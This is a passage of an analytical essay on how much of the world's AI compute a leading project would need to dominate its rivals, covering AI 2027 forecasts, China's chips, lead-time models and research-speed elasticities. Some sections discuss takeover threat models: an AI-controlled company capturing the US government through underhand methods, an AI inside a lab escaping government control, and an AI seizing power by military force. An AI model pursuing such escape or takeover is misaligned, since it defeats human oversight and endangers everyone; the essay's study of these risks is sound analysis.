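Dean's larger claim, that AGI projects would absorb most of the world's chips, is also on course so far. His figures for OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta add up to 21% at the end of 2024 and 65% at the end of 2027. If their joint share grew at a steady rate between those dates, it would have reached 31% at the end of 2025. The medians that Epoch AI published for the five laboratories add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 31% of the chips sold. The figures for Google's and Meta's laboratories involve guesswork, so this match is weaker evidence than it appears. The hard part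 is still to come, because the five would have to more than double their joint share by the end of 2027.

For OpenAI alone to reach 20% by the end of 2027, its share of chips sold would have to keep growing by about half each year. If that share grew by a third each year, as in Epoch's illustration of two companies gaining share on the rest, OpenAI would reach 15–16%, the bottom of Dean's range. Spending and revenue are growing at least as fast as Dean expected. He expected the leading company to spend $40 billion on compute in 2026, and OpenAI has committed about $50 billion. He expected the leading company's revenue to reach an annual rate of $50 billion by the end of 2026, and Anthropic was reportedly nearing $45 billion in May.

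xAI is the clearest miss. Dean expected it to add 1.3 million H100e in 2025 alone, relying on an announcement that it would spend about $30 billion on servers. Epoch's median for everything it used at the end of the year is 0.62 million, and it has since rented much of its capacity to Anthropic. The forecast did well on the group and on its leader, and worse on which of the others would keep up. That is a reason to treat the 16%, 12% and 11% in Dean's table as places in a field that different companies could fill.

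Dean counted in H100e, so his 12% for China should be compared with 5%, or about 9% with an allowance for smuggled chips. His figure also includes chips that Chinese companies rent in places like Malaysia and Singapore. He assumed that China used about half of the compute owned in the "rest of the world", but nobody has measured that share. Even so, the evidence suggests that AI 2027 overestimated China's compute in 2025.

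### Whether the forecast neglected Chinese chips

Many readers thought the opposite. One critic wrote that Dean's section on chip production "basically completely ignores China", and pointed to Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of the company's Ascend 910C chips so closely that they can share memory. Such links help large models run quickly, and quick models do most of the research in AI 2027. The critic added that Huawei's chips were no surprise, because developers had used them to train language models as early as 2022.

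Huawei announced CloudMatrix a week after AI 2027 came out, so the forecast could not have included it. The objection to the production section is fair as far as it goes. Dean derived world output from TSMC and from SK Hynix, a Korean memory maker, and he treated Chinese output only later, when he divided the chips among countries. But the story does contain a count of Chinese chips. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, China's stock doubles from 1.5 to 3 million H100e, and the increase has three parts:

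- 2 million Huawei 910Cs, equal to 800,000 H100e
- smuggled Nvidia chips, equal to 450,000 H100e
- about a million weaker chips imported legally, equal to 250,000 H100e

So more than half of the growth comes from Huawei. In the debate over CloudMatrix, another participant estimated that Huawei had enough parts for only about 1.1 million of these chips, because TSMC had made the processors and the memory was also imported. If that was right, the story's figure for Huawei was generous.

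The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, answered at greater length in *Why America Wins*. It estimated that the United States had about 75% of advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and it expected little change through 2027. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and export controls raised the price of their compute by around 60%. They were therefore buying about a sixth as much compute as American companies, so China would at best keep its share. CloudMatrix didn't change the group's mind, because it needs about twice as much silicon and memory as Nvidia's equivalent to do the same work.

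China is only a few months behind in the story despite a fivefold American advantage because, according to the AI Futures Project, what matters is how much compute a single project has. American chips are divided among competing companies, and the group estimated the leader's share at 10–15% in 2025, rising to 15–20% in 2026 and 2027. It assumed that the Chinese government would combine 10 of the country's 15 percentage points in one project. No Chinese company was near that share, and DeepSeek, the best known, had barely 1%. DeepCent's 10% is therefore a forecast about politics much more than about chips. Without the merger, OpenBrain's nearest rivals would all be American.

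SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is much more optimistic than the forecast about SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. It estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year (a die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating) if it made nothing else, and that it is on course to meet a large domestic demand. A die still needs memory and packaging before it is a usable chip. If China finished 5 million more 910Cs than Dean expected by the end of 2027 and gave them all to its national project, they would equal 2 million H100e at the story's conversion rate. That would narrow the race without changing who is ahead. China's AGI work would go from 12% of the world's compute to just under 14%, and the leader would fall from 20% to 19.6%.

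The date when AI begins to improve itself rapidly matters more. The AI Futures Project didn't expect the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to catch up in time for 2027, because SMIC lacks the extreme-ultraviolet machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. With mediocre enforcement of export controls, the group thought that China might produce significant amounts of its own chips in the early 2030s, and that America's lead would shrink to nearly nothing by 2030. It conceded that China would be in a strong position if rapid self-improvement began only in the 2030s.

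That concession matters more now than when the group wrote it. In the AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing to stop it. The group's earlier reasoning implies that the United States would have hardly any lead over China by then if export controls were weak. The 20-to-10 split assumes that everything happens by 2027.

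### Shares and amounts in other scenarios

Few other works specify how much compute a single dominant project would have. The table lists AI 2027 and its companion pieces alongside two works that measure something different.

| Work | Leading project | Largest rival project | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, August 2027 | 20% | 10% (DeepCent) | US companies 70% |
| Dean's forecast, December 2027 | 20% | 16% (Google) | China about 13% |
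| *Why America Wins*, 2027 | 15–20% | 10% (Chinese national effort, the only rival named) | US 75%, China 15% |
| Europe 2031, in 2031 | no figure | no figure | US just under 70%, China 15%, Europe 5%, others 11% |
| Epoch AI's American national project | 27 million H100e | no figure | no figure |

The first three rows come from the same group of people, so their agreement is no evidence that the figures are right.

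Europe 2031 also draws on the same group's work, but it examines how much bargaining power a continent gets from its data centres. The AI Futures Project had projected in 2025 that the world's AI compute would reach 435 GW by 2030. Europe 2031 projects slower growth, to about 370 GW by 2031, because of shortages of the machines that make advanced chips. Its 15% share for China is also measured in gigawatts. If Chinese chips remain as power-hungry as they are now, that share would be about 7% in H100e.

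One paper suggests that a region with enough compute can deter others from cutting off its access to AI models. What appears to be an earlier draft gives 50% of the world's compute as an example of a large enough share, while the published version says only "a meaningful share". Neither version bases its share on a calculation, and avoiding a cutoff is a far more modest aim than dominating others.

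Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates an amount of compute instead of a share. It combines projected revenues with America's portion of the world's compute, and estimates that an American national project could assemble about 27 million H100e. That is 27% of the world total that Dean forecast for the end of 2027, but more than the compute of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

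AI 2040 recommends, rather than predicts, that the American and Chinese governments agree to hold back superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the scenario as a story in which the United States makes only good choices while everyone else behaves naturally, including by trying to thwart it. The plan changes how much a share of compute matters because it includes significant efforts to slow the discovery of better algorithms. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement observed that most progress in the scenario then comes from additional compute.

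*Additional research for Plan A* includes a criticism from the researcher Tom Davidson, who worries that data centres keep multiplying under the agreement. He calls the extra chips "dry tinder". The rules keep these chips from being used for research that would lead to superintelligence, but if the agreement collapsed, their owners could quickly start using them for it. A country's share of the world's compute, which had given it little advantage, would then immediately give it a large one. Some supporters of a slowdown therefore prefer to limit chips and let research on algorithms continue. One of them thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

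Another commenter disagreed that chips are the thing to control. He expected that researchers who can publish freely would eventually find an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. A project that found it first could dominate with a very small share of the world's compute, and the percentages in the table would mean little. A defender of the plan answered that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute, so small laboratories are unlikely to make such a discovery. He didn't explain how he got the 90% figure, and both sides largely assumed that it mattered.

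## Whether to compare the leader with its nearest rival or with everyone else combined

AI 2027 gives its leading project, OpenBrain, 20% of the world's AI compute. That share looks comfortable when compared with the project's nearest rival, but hopeless when compared with everyone else combined.

| Opponent | Opponent's share | Leader's compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCent, the story's Chinese project | 10% | 2 to 1 |
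| Google's AGI work, in Dean's forecast | 16% | 1.25 to 1 |
| Google's and China's AGI work together, in Dean's forecast | 28% | 0.7 to 1 |
| Everyone else | 80% | 1 to 4 |

A project can be far ahead of its nearest rival while holding very little of the world's compute. If it has 4% and its nearest rival has 2%, its lead is two to one, the same as if they had 40% and 20%. The ratio of a project's compute to everyone else's combined is *s*/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the project's share of the world total. This ratio reaches 1 only when the project has half of the world's compute, and 2 only when it has two-thirds.

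### How short a lead might be enough

Kokotajlo wrote his 2019 post about soft takeoff (AI that improves without sudden jumps) to answer people who preferred to compare the leader with everyone else combined. They told him that one project could take over the world only if it innovated faster than all the others combined, and that this was implausible for any company whose AI was not yet superhuman. Kokotajlo thought this was the wrong comparison, and he began his own argument with how big a lead a country would need to defeat the rest of the world in a war.

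He borrowed the Elo rating from chess, where a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above Poland and would have been about as far above the entire world of 1910. From cases like this he inferred that, at several points in the last three centuries, a 30-year lead would have let one country conquer all the others. He considered the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, roughly in the sense that one new ship could beat all the old ones together. No country ever got 30 years ahead, because several industrialised at nearly the same time and kept one another in check.

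Christiano suggested that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but go 10 to 100 times as fast. At that pace, 30 years' worth of progress would take between about four months and three years. Kokotajlo concluded that a lead of that length might be decisive, and such leads are fairly common between technology companies. He put the chance that a single project would gain the ability to dominate at 30% or more, even in the kind of future Christiano described.

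The historical step is the weakest. Kokotajlo said he was no historian, and one critic replied that if the Germany of 1939 were moved back to 1910, it would soon run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 couldn't supply its tanks. The critic added that the United States suffered a political defeat in Afghanistan against weapons left over from a war that had ended in 1989. Kokotajlo at first disagreed about Germany but then conceded that the critic might be right, and he didn't know what lesson to draw from Afghanistan.

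Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses a different war to reach a similar number. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he suggests that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. But the coalition also had far more money and industry, so the war doesn't show the effect of better technology alone.

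### Leads in ideas and leads in time

This matters only if the leader keeps its lead while everything accelerates. Kokotajlo first defended that assumption with a simple model in which projects discover ideas and either publish them or keep them secret. Each project can use its own secret ideas and any published ones.

Suppose 1,000 ideas are public, the leader has 100 secret ones, and each of twenty rivals has 10. Together the rivals have 200 secrets, twice as many as the leader, but each rival can use at most 1,010 ideas, while the leader can use 1,100. His answer to the people who wanted to add up all the rivals was that twenty projects that keep secrets from one another don't amount to one large opponent. He expected the gap to widen, because the project that can use the most ideas should also find new ones fastest.

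In early 2021 he withdrew part of the argument. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused a lead counted in hoarded ideas with a lead counted in clock time. One converts between them by dividing:

clock-time lead = ideas ahead / ideas the rival gains per year

If the leader has 100 hoarded ideas and its rival has 10, the leader is 90 ahead. A rival that gains 100 ideas a year needs about eleven months to catch up. If shared discoveries then raise the rival's pace tenfold, to 1,000 ideas a year, it can close the same gap in 33 days, so the leader's lead shrinks by about ten months without any theft.

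The leader speeds up as well, so its stock of secrets should grow, but its lead in time can still shrink. Suppose that in one fast year both projects pick up 900 ideas from public discoveries, the leader finds another 100 by itself and the rival finds another 50. The leader's advantage grows by 50 ideas, to 140. The rival is now gaining 950 ideas a year, so it needs 0.15 years, less than two months, to catch up. To keep its original eleven-month lead, the leader would have to be 855 ideas ahead.

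Kokotajlo compares the public discoveries to a strong tailwind for two cars that are speeding up. The front car gets slightly further ahead in distance, but the time gap between them almost disappears.

The result is different if every project hoards its ideas. Suppose that each project doubles its stock of ideas every year and that the leader started a year earlier. It has 200 ideas when the rival has 100, then 400 against 200, then 800 against 400. The gap in ideas keeps doubling, but the rival stays one year behind. The original argument still holds in this case, because the lead needed for dominance shrinks as progress accelerates, while the actual lead stays at one year. Once progress is 30 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a one-year lead is enough.

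When most progress comes from shared discoveries, the lead a project has and the lead it needs shrink roughly in proportion as progress accelerates. A project with a thirtieth of the necessary lead before the acceleration still has roughly a thirtieth afterwards. Kokotajlo concluded that, for a leader responsible for only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

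He didn't think this ruled out dominance, because spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research, which would help a leader keep its secrets. He also conceded that his model was rough. When a commenter suggested that the power to dominate should depend directly on the lead in ideas, he agreed that it might and said he would like to see data on whether the necessary lead in years has fallen as ideas have come faster. The range of 0.3 to 3 years was scaled down from a guess, and it will remain a guess until someone collects such data.

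### What the others do with their results

To apply the same model to compute shares, assume that every project starts at the same level, that each percentage point of the world's compute produces one new idea a year, and that no two projects find the same idea. The leader has 20 points, and the others have 80 combined.

| What the other projects do | Leader's new ideas in a year | Rival's new ideas in a year | Leader's position |
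|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything secret (DeepCent is the rival) | 20 | 10 | 1 year ahead |
| Keep everything secret (Google is the rival) | 20 | 16 | 3 months ahead |
| Publish everything, while the leader publishes nothing | 100 | 80 | 3 months ahead of everyone |
| Share with one another and shut the leader out | 20 | 80 | 3 years behind |

Open publication helps weaker rivals catch up, moving DeepCent from a year behind to three months behind. It doesn't put the leader behind, because the leader reads the publications too. The leader falls behind only if the others share research among themselves and exclude the leader. In a research race, the leader should therefore be compared with everyone else combined only when the others act like a single closed project.

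Assuming that nobody duplicates anybody's work overstates what the pool can produce. Ten laboratories working on the same problem will often find the same answer, as Kokotajlo's own model allows, so 80 points of scattered compute would produce fewer than 80 distinct ideas. The assumption that ideas are what counts, however, favors the leader. Kokotajlo thought that AI progress comes largely from a few gifted people talking to each other, but he recognized that Christiano gave more weight to compute, energy and data. If Christiano is right, a leader gains less from reading its rivals' papers, because that doesn't give it their chips.

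A company that keeps its technology secret also gives up the income from selling it, which could fund further development. Kokotajlo answered that investors and parent companies will fund a laboratory at a loss for years, and gave the example of DeepMind, which was then losing something like a billion dollars a year. But if AI makes the whole economy grow very fast, backers who could afford the leading project one year may not have enough money to keep it in the lead a few years later. A company can partly avoid the choice between secrecy and income by selling the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

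### The 30% judgment and the difference between a company and a state

After correcting his mistake, Kokotajlo still thought one company could account for enough of the world's progress to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He judged in his *Review* that a corporation doing 30% of the "strategically relevant" research at the beginning of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead.

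Kokotajlo didn't explain how he arrived at 30%, and his figure is a share of the relevant research rather than of the chips. Many of the world's AI chips are used to select advertisements or do other work that has no bearing on a race. In Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, the six users working on AGI have 74–77% of the world's compute, depending on which of his two figures for xAI is used. A leader with 20% of the world's compute would have 26–27% of the compute held by those six. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 28% of the compute of the five American laboratories for which Epoch AI publishes estimates, though adding Chinese laboratories would lower the figure. So a scenario that gives its leader 20% of the world's compute is close to Kokotajlo's 30%, provided that the leader does as much research per chip as its competitors.

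Christiano partly agreed. He wrote that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" in technology and eventually win a war easily, and he expected this to take less and less time as progress accelerated. He didn't think a company could do the same. To have more compute than all others combined, a project would need a large fraction of the world's spending, and he thought anything so big would be a coalition of states. Unlike a company, a state can also tax an economy that is growing on publicly available AI and use the money to fund a project that publishes nothing.

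Kokotajlo suspected that they were partly talking past each other. He was imagining a company that gained control of the American government through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods, all improved by its technology, rather than one that went to war with the United States. He usually supposed that AIs had already taken over the company. Such a company would have to overcome whatever protects the government from capture, but it wouldn't have to be stronger than the rest of the world, and once it controlled the government it could count the state's resources as its own.

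Another participant in the debate objected that the 30-year figure came from great powers, which were already a sizeable part of the world, and so didn't apply to a laboratory with a billion dollars a year. Such a laboratory spends about a hundred-thousandth of what the world does and would need about seventeen doublings to match it. A project with 20% of the world's AI compute needs its share to grow by a factor of 2.5, or about one and a third doublings, to reach half. The objection is therefore weaker when applied to AI 2027 than to the small teams people had in mind a decade ago, at least if compute is what matters.

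A commenter on Kokotajlo's *Review* argued that an AI with resources equivalent to more than half of the world's economic output could probably take over by military force alone, without clever persuasion or unproven technology. He treated this as an upper bound on the true requirement. He also wanted a lower bound, so that one could estimate somewhere in between, but didn't have a good one. Kokotajlo preferred to list the particular skills that might let a faction win and find a measure for each.

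The bound is about output, and a project with half of the world's AI compute would have far less than half of the world's output. Even spending a trillion dollars a year on chips and data centres would take less than 1% of what the world economy produces. Until AI does a large part of the world's work, a project could own every AI chip and still be far below the commenter's threshold.

Others have suggested that the threshold is needlessly high. In the discussion of KatjaGrace's summary, one reader argued that a project has to overcome only the parts of the world that could stop it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano replied that a team with a billion dollars would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if its productivity rose a thousandfold. Sotala's case, in which a small edge in biological warfare is enough, would lower the requirement much further, but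 none of these arguments gives a minimum share.

### Whether the rivals would combine

In Dean's forecast, Google has 16% of the world's compute for its AGI work and Meta has 6%. Together they would have 22%, more than the leader's 20%. The leader would therefore lose its lead if Google found even one modest-sized partner.

In his contribution to KatjaGrace's summary, Christiano argued that even in a war, where selling technology may strengthen an enemy, coalitions would form and share it more widely until at most a handful of factions remained. Kokotajlo observed that the second to tenth most powerful countries could usually gang up on the first but seldom do. He expected two or three blocs of nearly equal strength, and added that a successful coalition would be another project that might itself gain a decisive advantage.

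He also saw a practical difficulty in shutting the leader out. A broad coalition contains many organisations, any one of which could leak or sell a secret, whereas the leader has only one organisation to guard. If the members were strong enough to enforce an embargo on information across most of the world economy, they could probably close the leading project down. Christiano replied that he thought a coalition would look much like the ordinary world economy, in which companies pay for one another's technology, and needn't be a conspiracy run by a few chief executives. He thought a leader who refused to trade would get poorer.

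Distrust is the main obstacle to countries joining forces. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* notes that successful international projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider and the Human Genome Project, existed mainly to share costs. An AI project would have enormous military importance, so a country that thought it could succeed alone might prefer to, and one that joined might fear that its partners would take the joint results for a secret programme at home. One of KatjaGrace's readers pointed out that cheating is easier with AI than with nuclear energy, because a country breaking away from a shared nuclear project still needs reactors and fissile material, while the essentials of an AI project might fit on a few memory sticks.

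Bostrom's example is the Reykjavík summit of 1986, where Reagan offered to share the missile defences that the United States was developing. Gorbachev thought the offer was a trick, and said the Americans weren't even willing to share their technology for milking cows. Allies share somewhat more. The United States worked on the atomic bomb with Britain and Canada, but hid the project from the Soviet Union, which was also a wartime ally. After the war, the Baruch Plan proposed putting nuclear technology under an international agency in which the great powers would have no veto. Stalin rejected it because the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union. Bostrom infers that countries may need to build a close and trusting relationship before the technology arrives.

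That takes time, which the rivals may not have. Bostrom looks at six technology races of the last century, including those for the fission bomb and the first satellite, and puts the gap between the leader and the next country at 1 to 60 months. He then works through a case in which an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the "crossover", the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead has a strong superintelligence in month 12. Its rival reaches human level in month 6 and the crossover in month 15. The lead stays at six months throughout, as it does in Kokotajlo's model when everyone hoards, but for three months the leader has a superintelligence while its rival's AI still depends mostly on human effort to improve.

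In that case the other projects would have to notice what was happening, agree on terms and merge their work within a year, preferably within nine months. They could do better by starting before anyone knows who will win. *Superintelligence 28*, a later chapter summary for the same reading group, gives this as a reason to collaborate early, but adds that early collaboration is hard to arrange because people don't yet think the project is important. In a comment contributed to the summary, the policy researcher Miles Brundage doubted that a highly secretive international effort would make sense if building AI turned out to be slow and incremental, though a slow race would give rivals time to combine.

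Rivals can also act together without sharing any research. They can refuse to sell chips to the leader, which takes much less trust than giving a competitor their best algorithms. Their power to do this depends on how much of the chip supply they control, however little compute they use themselves.

### The British two-power standard

Britain faced a similar question about how many foreign navies its own should be able to match, and for about two decades its official answer was the two-power standard. According to the Churchill Archives Centre's *German naval threat*, Britain adopted the standard in 1889, and it required a fleet larger than the next two combined. But Lord George Hamilton, who ran the navy as First Lord of the Admiralty, described it as equality, telling Parliament that by 1894 the navy would equal any two others in fighting power, according to Hansard's *British and Foreign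 Navies*. The United Press Association's *The British Navy* reported that in November 1908 the prime minister, Asquith, accepted the standard with a margin of 10% in armoured ships.

Under Dean's forecast, the standard would require the leader to match the combined shares of Google (16%) and China's AGI work (12%). That comes to 28%, or about 31% with Asquith's margin. OpenBrain's 20% is well short of both figures.

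By 1912 the Admiralty had stopped using the two-power standard, and Winston Churchill, then First Lord, explained why in a speech printed in Hansard's *Navy Estimates 1912-13* (1912). The standard had made sense when the next two navies belonged to France and Russia, because they were also "the most probable adverse diplomatic combination". An alliance like that was weaker than a single opponent because two governments had to agree and two fleets had to cooperate. Germany had since built a very powerful navy under one government and close to British shores. Churchill thought the force needed against the most likely alliance was now not much greater than the force needed against Germany alone. Some people had kept using the standard by counting the United States as one of the two powers, and he thought it made much less sense that way.

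The Admiralty had in fact been building 60% more battleships of the modern "Dreadnought" type than Germany. To have 60% more compute than Google, which has 16% of the world's total, a project would need about 26%. To have 60% more than DeepCent, which has 10%, it would need 16%. OpenBrain has that margin over DeepCent but not over Google. Churchill added that 60% was acceptable only because Britain had so many good older ships, and that the margin would have to rise as they aged. A compute ratio likewise leaves out each side's other resources, including better algorithms.

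Rivals can respond to whichever rule the leader adopts. In the debate of May 1889, also in Hansard, an MP asked whether Britain would keep enlarging its fleet if France built more ships in reply, and where such a policy would end. France and Russia did raise their naval spending, according to EBSCO's article on the Naval Defence Act. Similarly, a laboratory that doubles its chips to reach a 28% share will fall short if the others double theirs too.

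The analogy also gives percentages that are too low for a decisive strategic advantage. Britain wanted to avoid losing a war at sea, and a fleet equal to two others can do that without being able to dominate anyone. A project that seeks domination would presumably need a larger share.

### A rule for choosing the comparison

Churchill's test carries over better than his percentages. One asks which rivals would actually combine against the leader, and in time to matter, and then adds up their compute:

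compute ratio = leader's share / combined share of the strongest group likely to act as one

The strongest group of rivals is the nearest rival alone if none would combine, and everyone else if all of them would. Most cases fall somewhere in between, and where they fall depends on the conditions.

| Conditions | Compare the leader with |
|---|---|
| Rivals keep their results secret, distrust each other and have only months | The nearest rival |
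| Rivals publish most of what they find | The nearest rival, but count its public sources as part of its research pace |
| An alliance or a common government lets some rivals share results and exclude the leader | That group's combined compute |
| The leader threatens everyone openly, and slowly enough for them to organise | Everyone else combined |

The right comparison also depends on who the leader is and whether its government supports it. If OpenBrain works for the American government, Google is unlikely to join China against it, and DeepCent's 10% is the natural comparison. If OpenBrain, or an AI inside it, is trying to escape the government's control, then Google is a rival, and the government may order other American companies to help stop OpenBrain. American companies have 70% of the world's compute in the story and OpenBrain has only 20%, so it then faces an opponent with perhaps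 half of the world's compute.

A project with more compute than everyone else combined would still have the most even if all its rivals joined together. But a project may dominate its rivals with less than that if they can't or won't combine, so a share below 50% doesn't prove safety.

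## How a larger share speeds up AI research

A project with twice its rival's compute won't necessarily do research twice as fast. Some of its experiments will duplicate one another, some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones, and its researchers may run out of ideas worth testing. The simplest model allows for this by raising the compute ratio to a power, *a*:

speed ratio = (compute ratio)^*a*

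Economists call the exponent *a* an elasticity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output from a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If *a* is 1, research speed rises in proportion to compute. If *a* is 0.5, speed rises with the square root of compute, so a project needs four times the chips to go twice as fast. If *a* is 0.2, it needs 32 times the chips to double its speed.

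| *a* | Speed ratio with 2 times the compute | Lead after one year | Speed ratio with 5 times the compute | Lead after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 months | 5 | 4 years |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 5 months | 2.24 | 15 months |
| 0.2 | 1.15 | just under 2 months | 1.38 | 4 to 5 months |

These are clock-time leads, for projects that start level and keep a constant pace.

### The powers that AI 2027 implies

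One can also run the formula backwards, from a scenario's speeds to its value of *a*:

*a* = log(speed ratio) / log(compute ratio)

In AI 2027's scenario, OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute in August 2027, and its research speed multiplier is 25 to DeepCent's 10. If the two companies would move equally fast without AI, OpenBrain is 2.5 times as fast, and *a* is about 1.3. But the same chapter also describes DeepCent as moving at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute, which makes *a* exactly 1.

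A power above 1 would mean that doubling the chips more than doubles the speed. Chips alone are unlikely to do that. In the story, OpenBrain also has a newer model, Agent-3, while DeepCent is running an improved version of Agent-2, which China stole in February. If Agent-3 made research 1.5 times as fast as Agent-2 on the same hardware, compute would account for a factor of only 1.67, and *a* would fall to 0.74.

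In the more hopeful of the story's two endings, OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute by February 2028, but their multipliers are 200 and 150. The same calculation gives *a* = 0.18. Taken literally, this means that within six months compute went from mattering a great deal to hardly mattering.

The more likely explanation is that the two projects differ in other ways. In this ending, OpenBrain has slowed down to make its AI safer, which gives DeepCent time to improve its models and makes OpenBrain's extra chips look less useful than they are. Any damage from American cyberattacks on DeepCent makes those chips look more useful.

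The multipliers also leave out how fast each project would be without AI, and a project with five times the chips would presumably be faster even then. If *a* were 0.5 for unaided research, OpenBrain would start out 2.24 times as fast as DeepCent. Multiplying that by 200/150 makes it about three times as fast, which raises *a* from 0.18 to 0.68. The story's numbers are therefore compatible with almost any view of how much compute matters. They are also its authors' guesses, so they couldn't settle the question even if they were consistent.

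### What laboratories' budgets suggest

How laboratories divide their spending between compute and researchers gives some evidence about *a*. Suppose a laboratory spends $2 on compute for every $1 on researchers, and this split is optimal, so an extra dollar spent on either would raise research output by the same amount. Adding 1% more compute costs twice as much as adding 1% more researchers, so it must also raise output by twice as much. If adding 1% more of both raises output by 1%, compute accounts for two-thirds of the increase and *a* is 0.67.

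Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied this reasoning to OpenAI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They guessed that compute took between 59% and 75% of its research spending, with 67% as their central figure. If the share is 67%, then with the same staff, a project with twice the compute would have 1.6 times the research output, and one with five times the compute would have 2.9 times.

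This leaves out duplicated work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of automated research, accounts for it with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter. When the parameter is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. An online post, *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, uses 0.7 for additional staff, so twice as many researchers get 1.6 times as much done. If 0.7 applies to research as a whole, *a* drops from 0.67 to 0.47.

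Both figures depend on laboratories correctly judging the value of experiments. If a company overestimates that value, it will spend too much on chips, and an estimate of *a* based on its budget will be too high. Another limitation is that the method measures the benefit of slightly more compute, which may be a poor guide to the benefit of five times as much.

Past progress is a weak check on *a* because laboratories have added staff and chips at the same time. The post on the software-only singularity estimates that algorithms improve three- to fourfold a year, while labour grows 1.6-fold (after allowing for duplication) and hardware fourfold. These growth rates are consistent with a high *a*, if hardware drove most of the improvement, or a low *a*, if researchers did.

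### When the researchers run on chips too

Estimates based on budgets hold the number of researchers fixed while compute changes, but that assumption no longer holds once AIs do the research. A project with twice its rival's compute can then run twice as many copies of an equally good AI and twice as many experiments, if it divides its chips in the same proportions. Its research would go twice as fast if no work were duplicated. On the figures above, *a* rises from 0.47 to 0.7 with duplication, or from 0.67 to 1 without it.

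Automating research should therefore make compute share more important. The change would be gradual, because people will probably keep doing some of the work for a while. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research as many interdependent tasks, where those that only humans can do hold back the rest. If three people have to approve every new design, a project with twice the chips may just have more designs waiting for approval.

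### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

Researchers disagree about how much a huge AI workforce could achieve if the supply of chips for experiments stayed the same. Suppose every experiment needs one researcher and 100 chips. A laboratory with ten researchers and 1,000 chips can run ten experiments at once, and adding a thousand AI researchers won't let it run more. But if the AI researchers find ways to learn the same things from experiments that use a tenth as many chips, their labour replaces some of the chips.

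The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another in this way. Economists infer it from how buyers respond to prices. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a laboratory with an elasticity of 2 will use four times as much compute per researcher, and one with an elasticity of 0.5 will use 1.4 times as much. A laboratory with an elasticity of zero will keep the same amount of compute per researcher, because neither input can replace the other. Inputs are substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

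Epoch AI has made the best-known argument that a shortage of compute would eventually stop an AI workforce from speeding up research further. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, quotes the argument and responds to it. Epoch AI admitted that nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so it borrowed the figure of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. It concluded that progress from software alone would stall before efficiency improved tenfold.

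Davidson reconstructed the argument with a standard formula for combining two inputs. With *C* for compute, *L* for labour and σ for the elasticity of substitution,

research speed = (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose *C* and *L* both equal 1 today, and *L* then grows without limit while *C* stays at 1. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero and research speed approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/ρ).

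| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible speed (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 102 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 or more | no ceiling |

Small differences in the elasticity have large effects. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in September 2027, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast. They speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold, because OpenBrain is short of compute for experiments. Under this formula, even that speedup requires an elasticity of at least 0.85, well above the figure for manufacturing.

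Davidson thought that figure was a poor guide to AI research, for several reasons.

- Economists estimate the elasticity from situations in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold. An AI workforce could change the ratio by many factors of ten.
- The estimates cover more workers, but not smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed, at the median, that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.
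- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them.
- A project needs only one route to better AI that doesn't use much compute, such as extrapolating from small experiments, and would switch to whichever route worked best.

He also considered any ceiling below a tenfold speedup implausible. An elasticity of 0.71, for example, would mean that even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers couldn't make progress more than six times as fast as today. He thought the elasticity was most likely between 0.83 and 1. Even so, he gave only a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defined as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year without more hardware.

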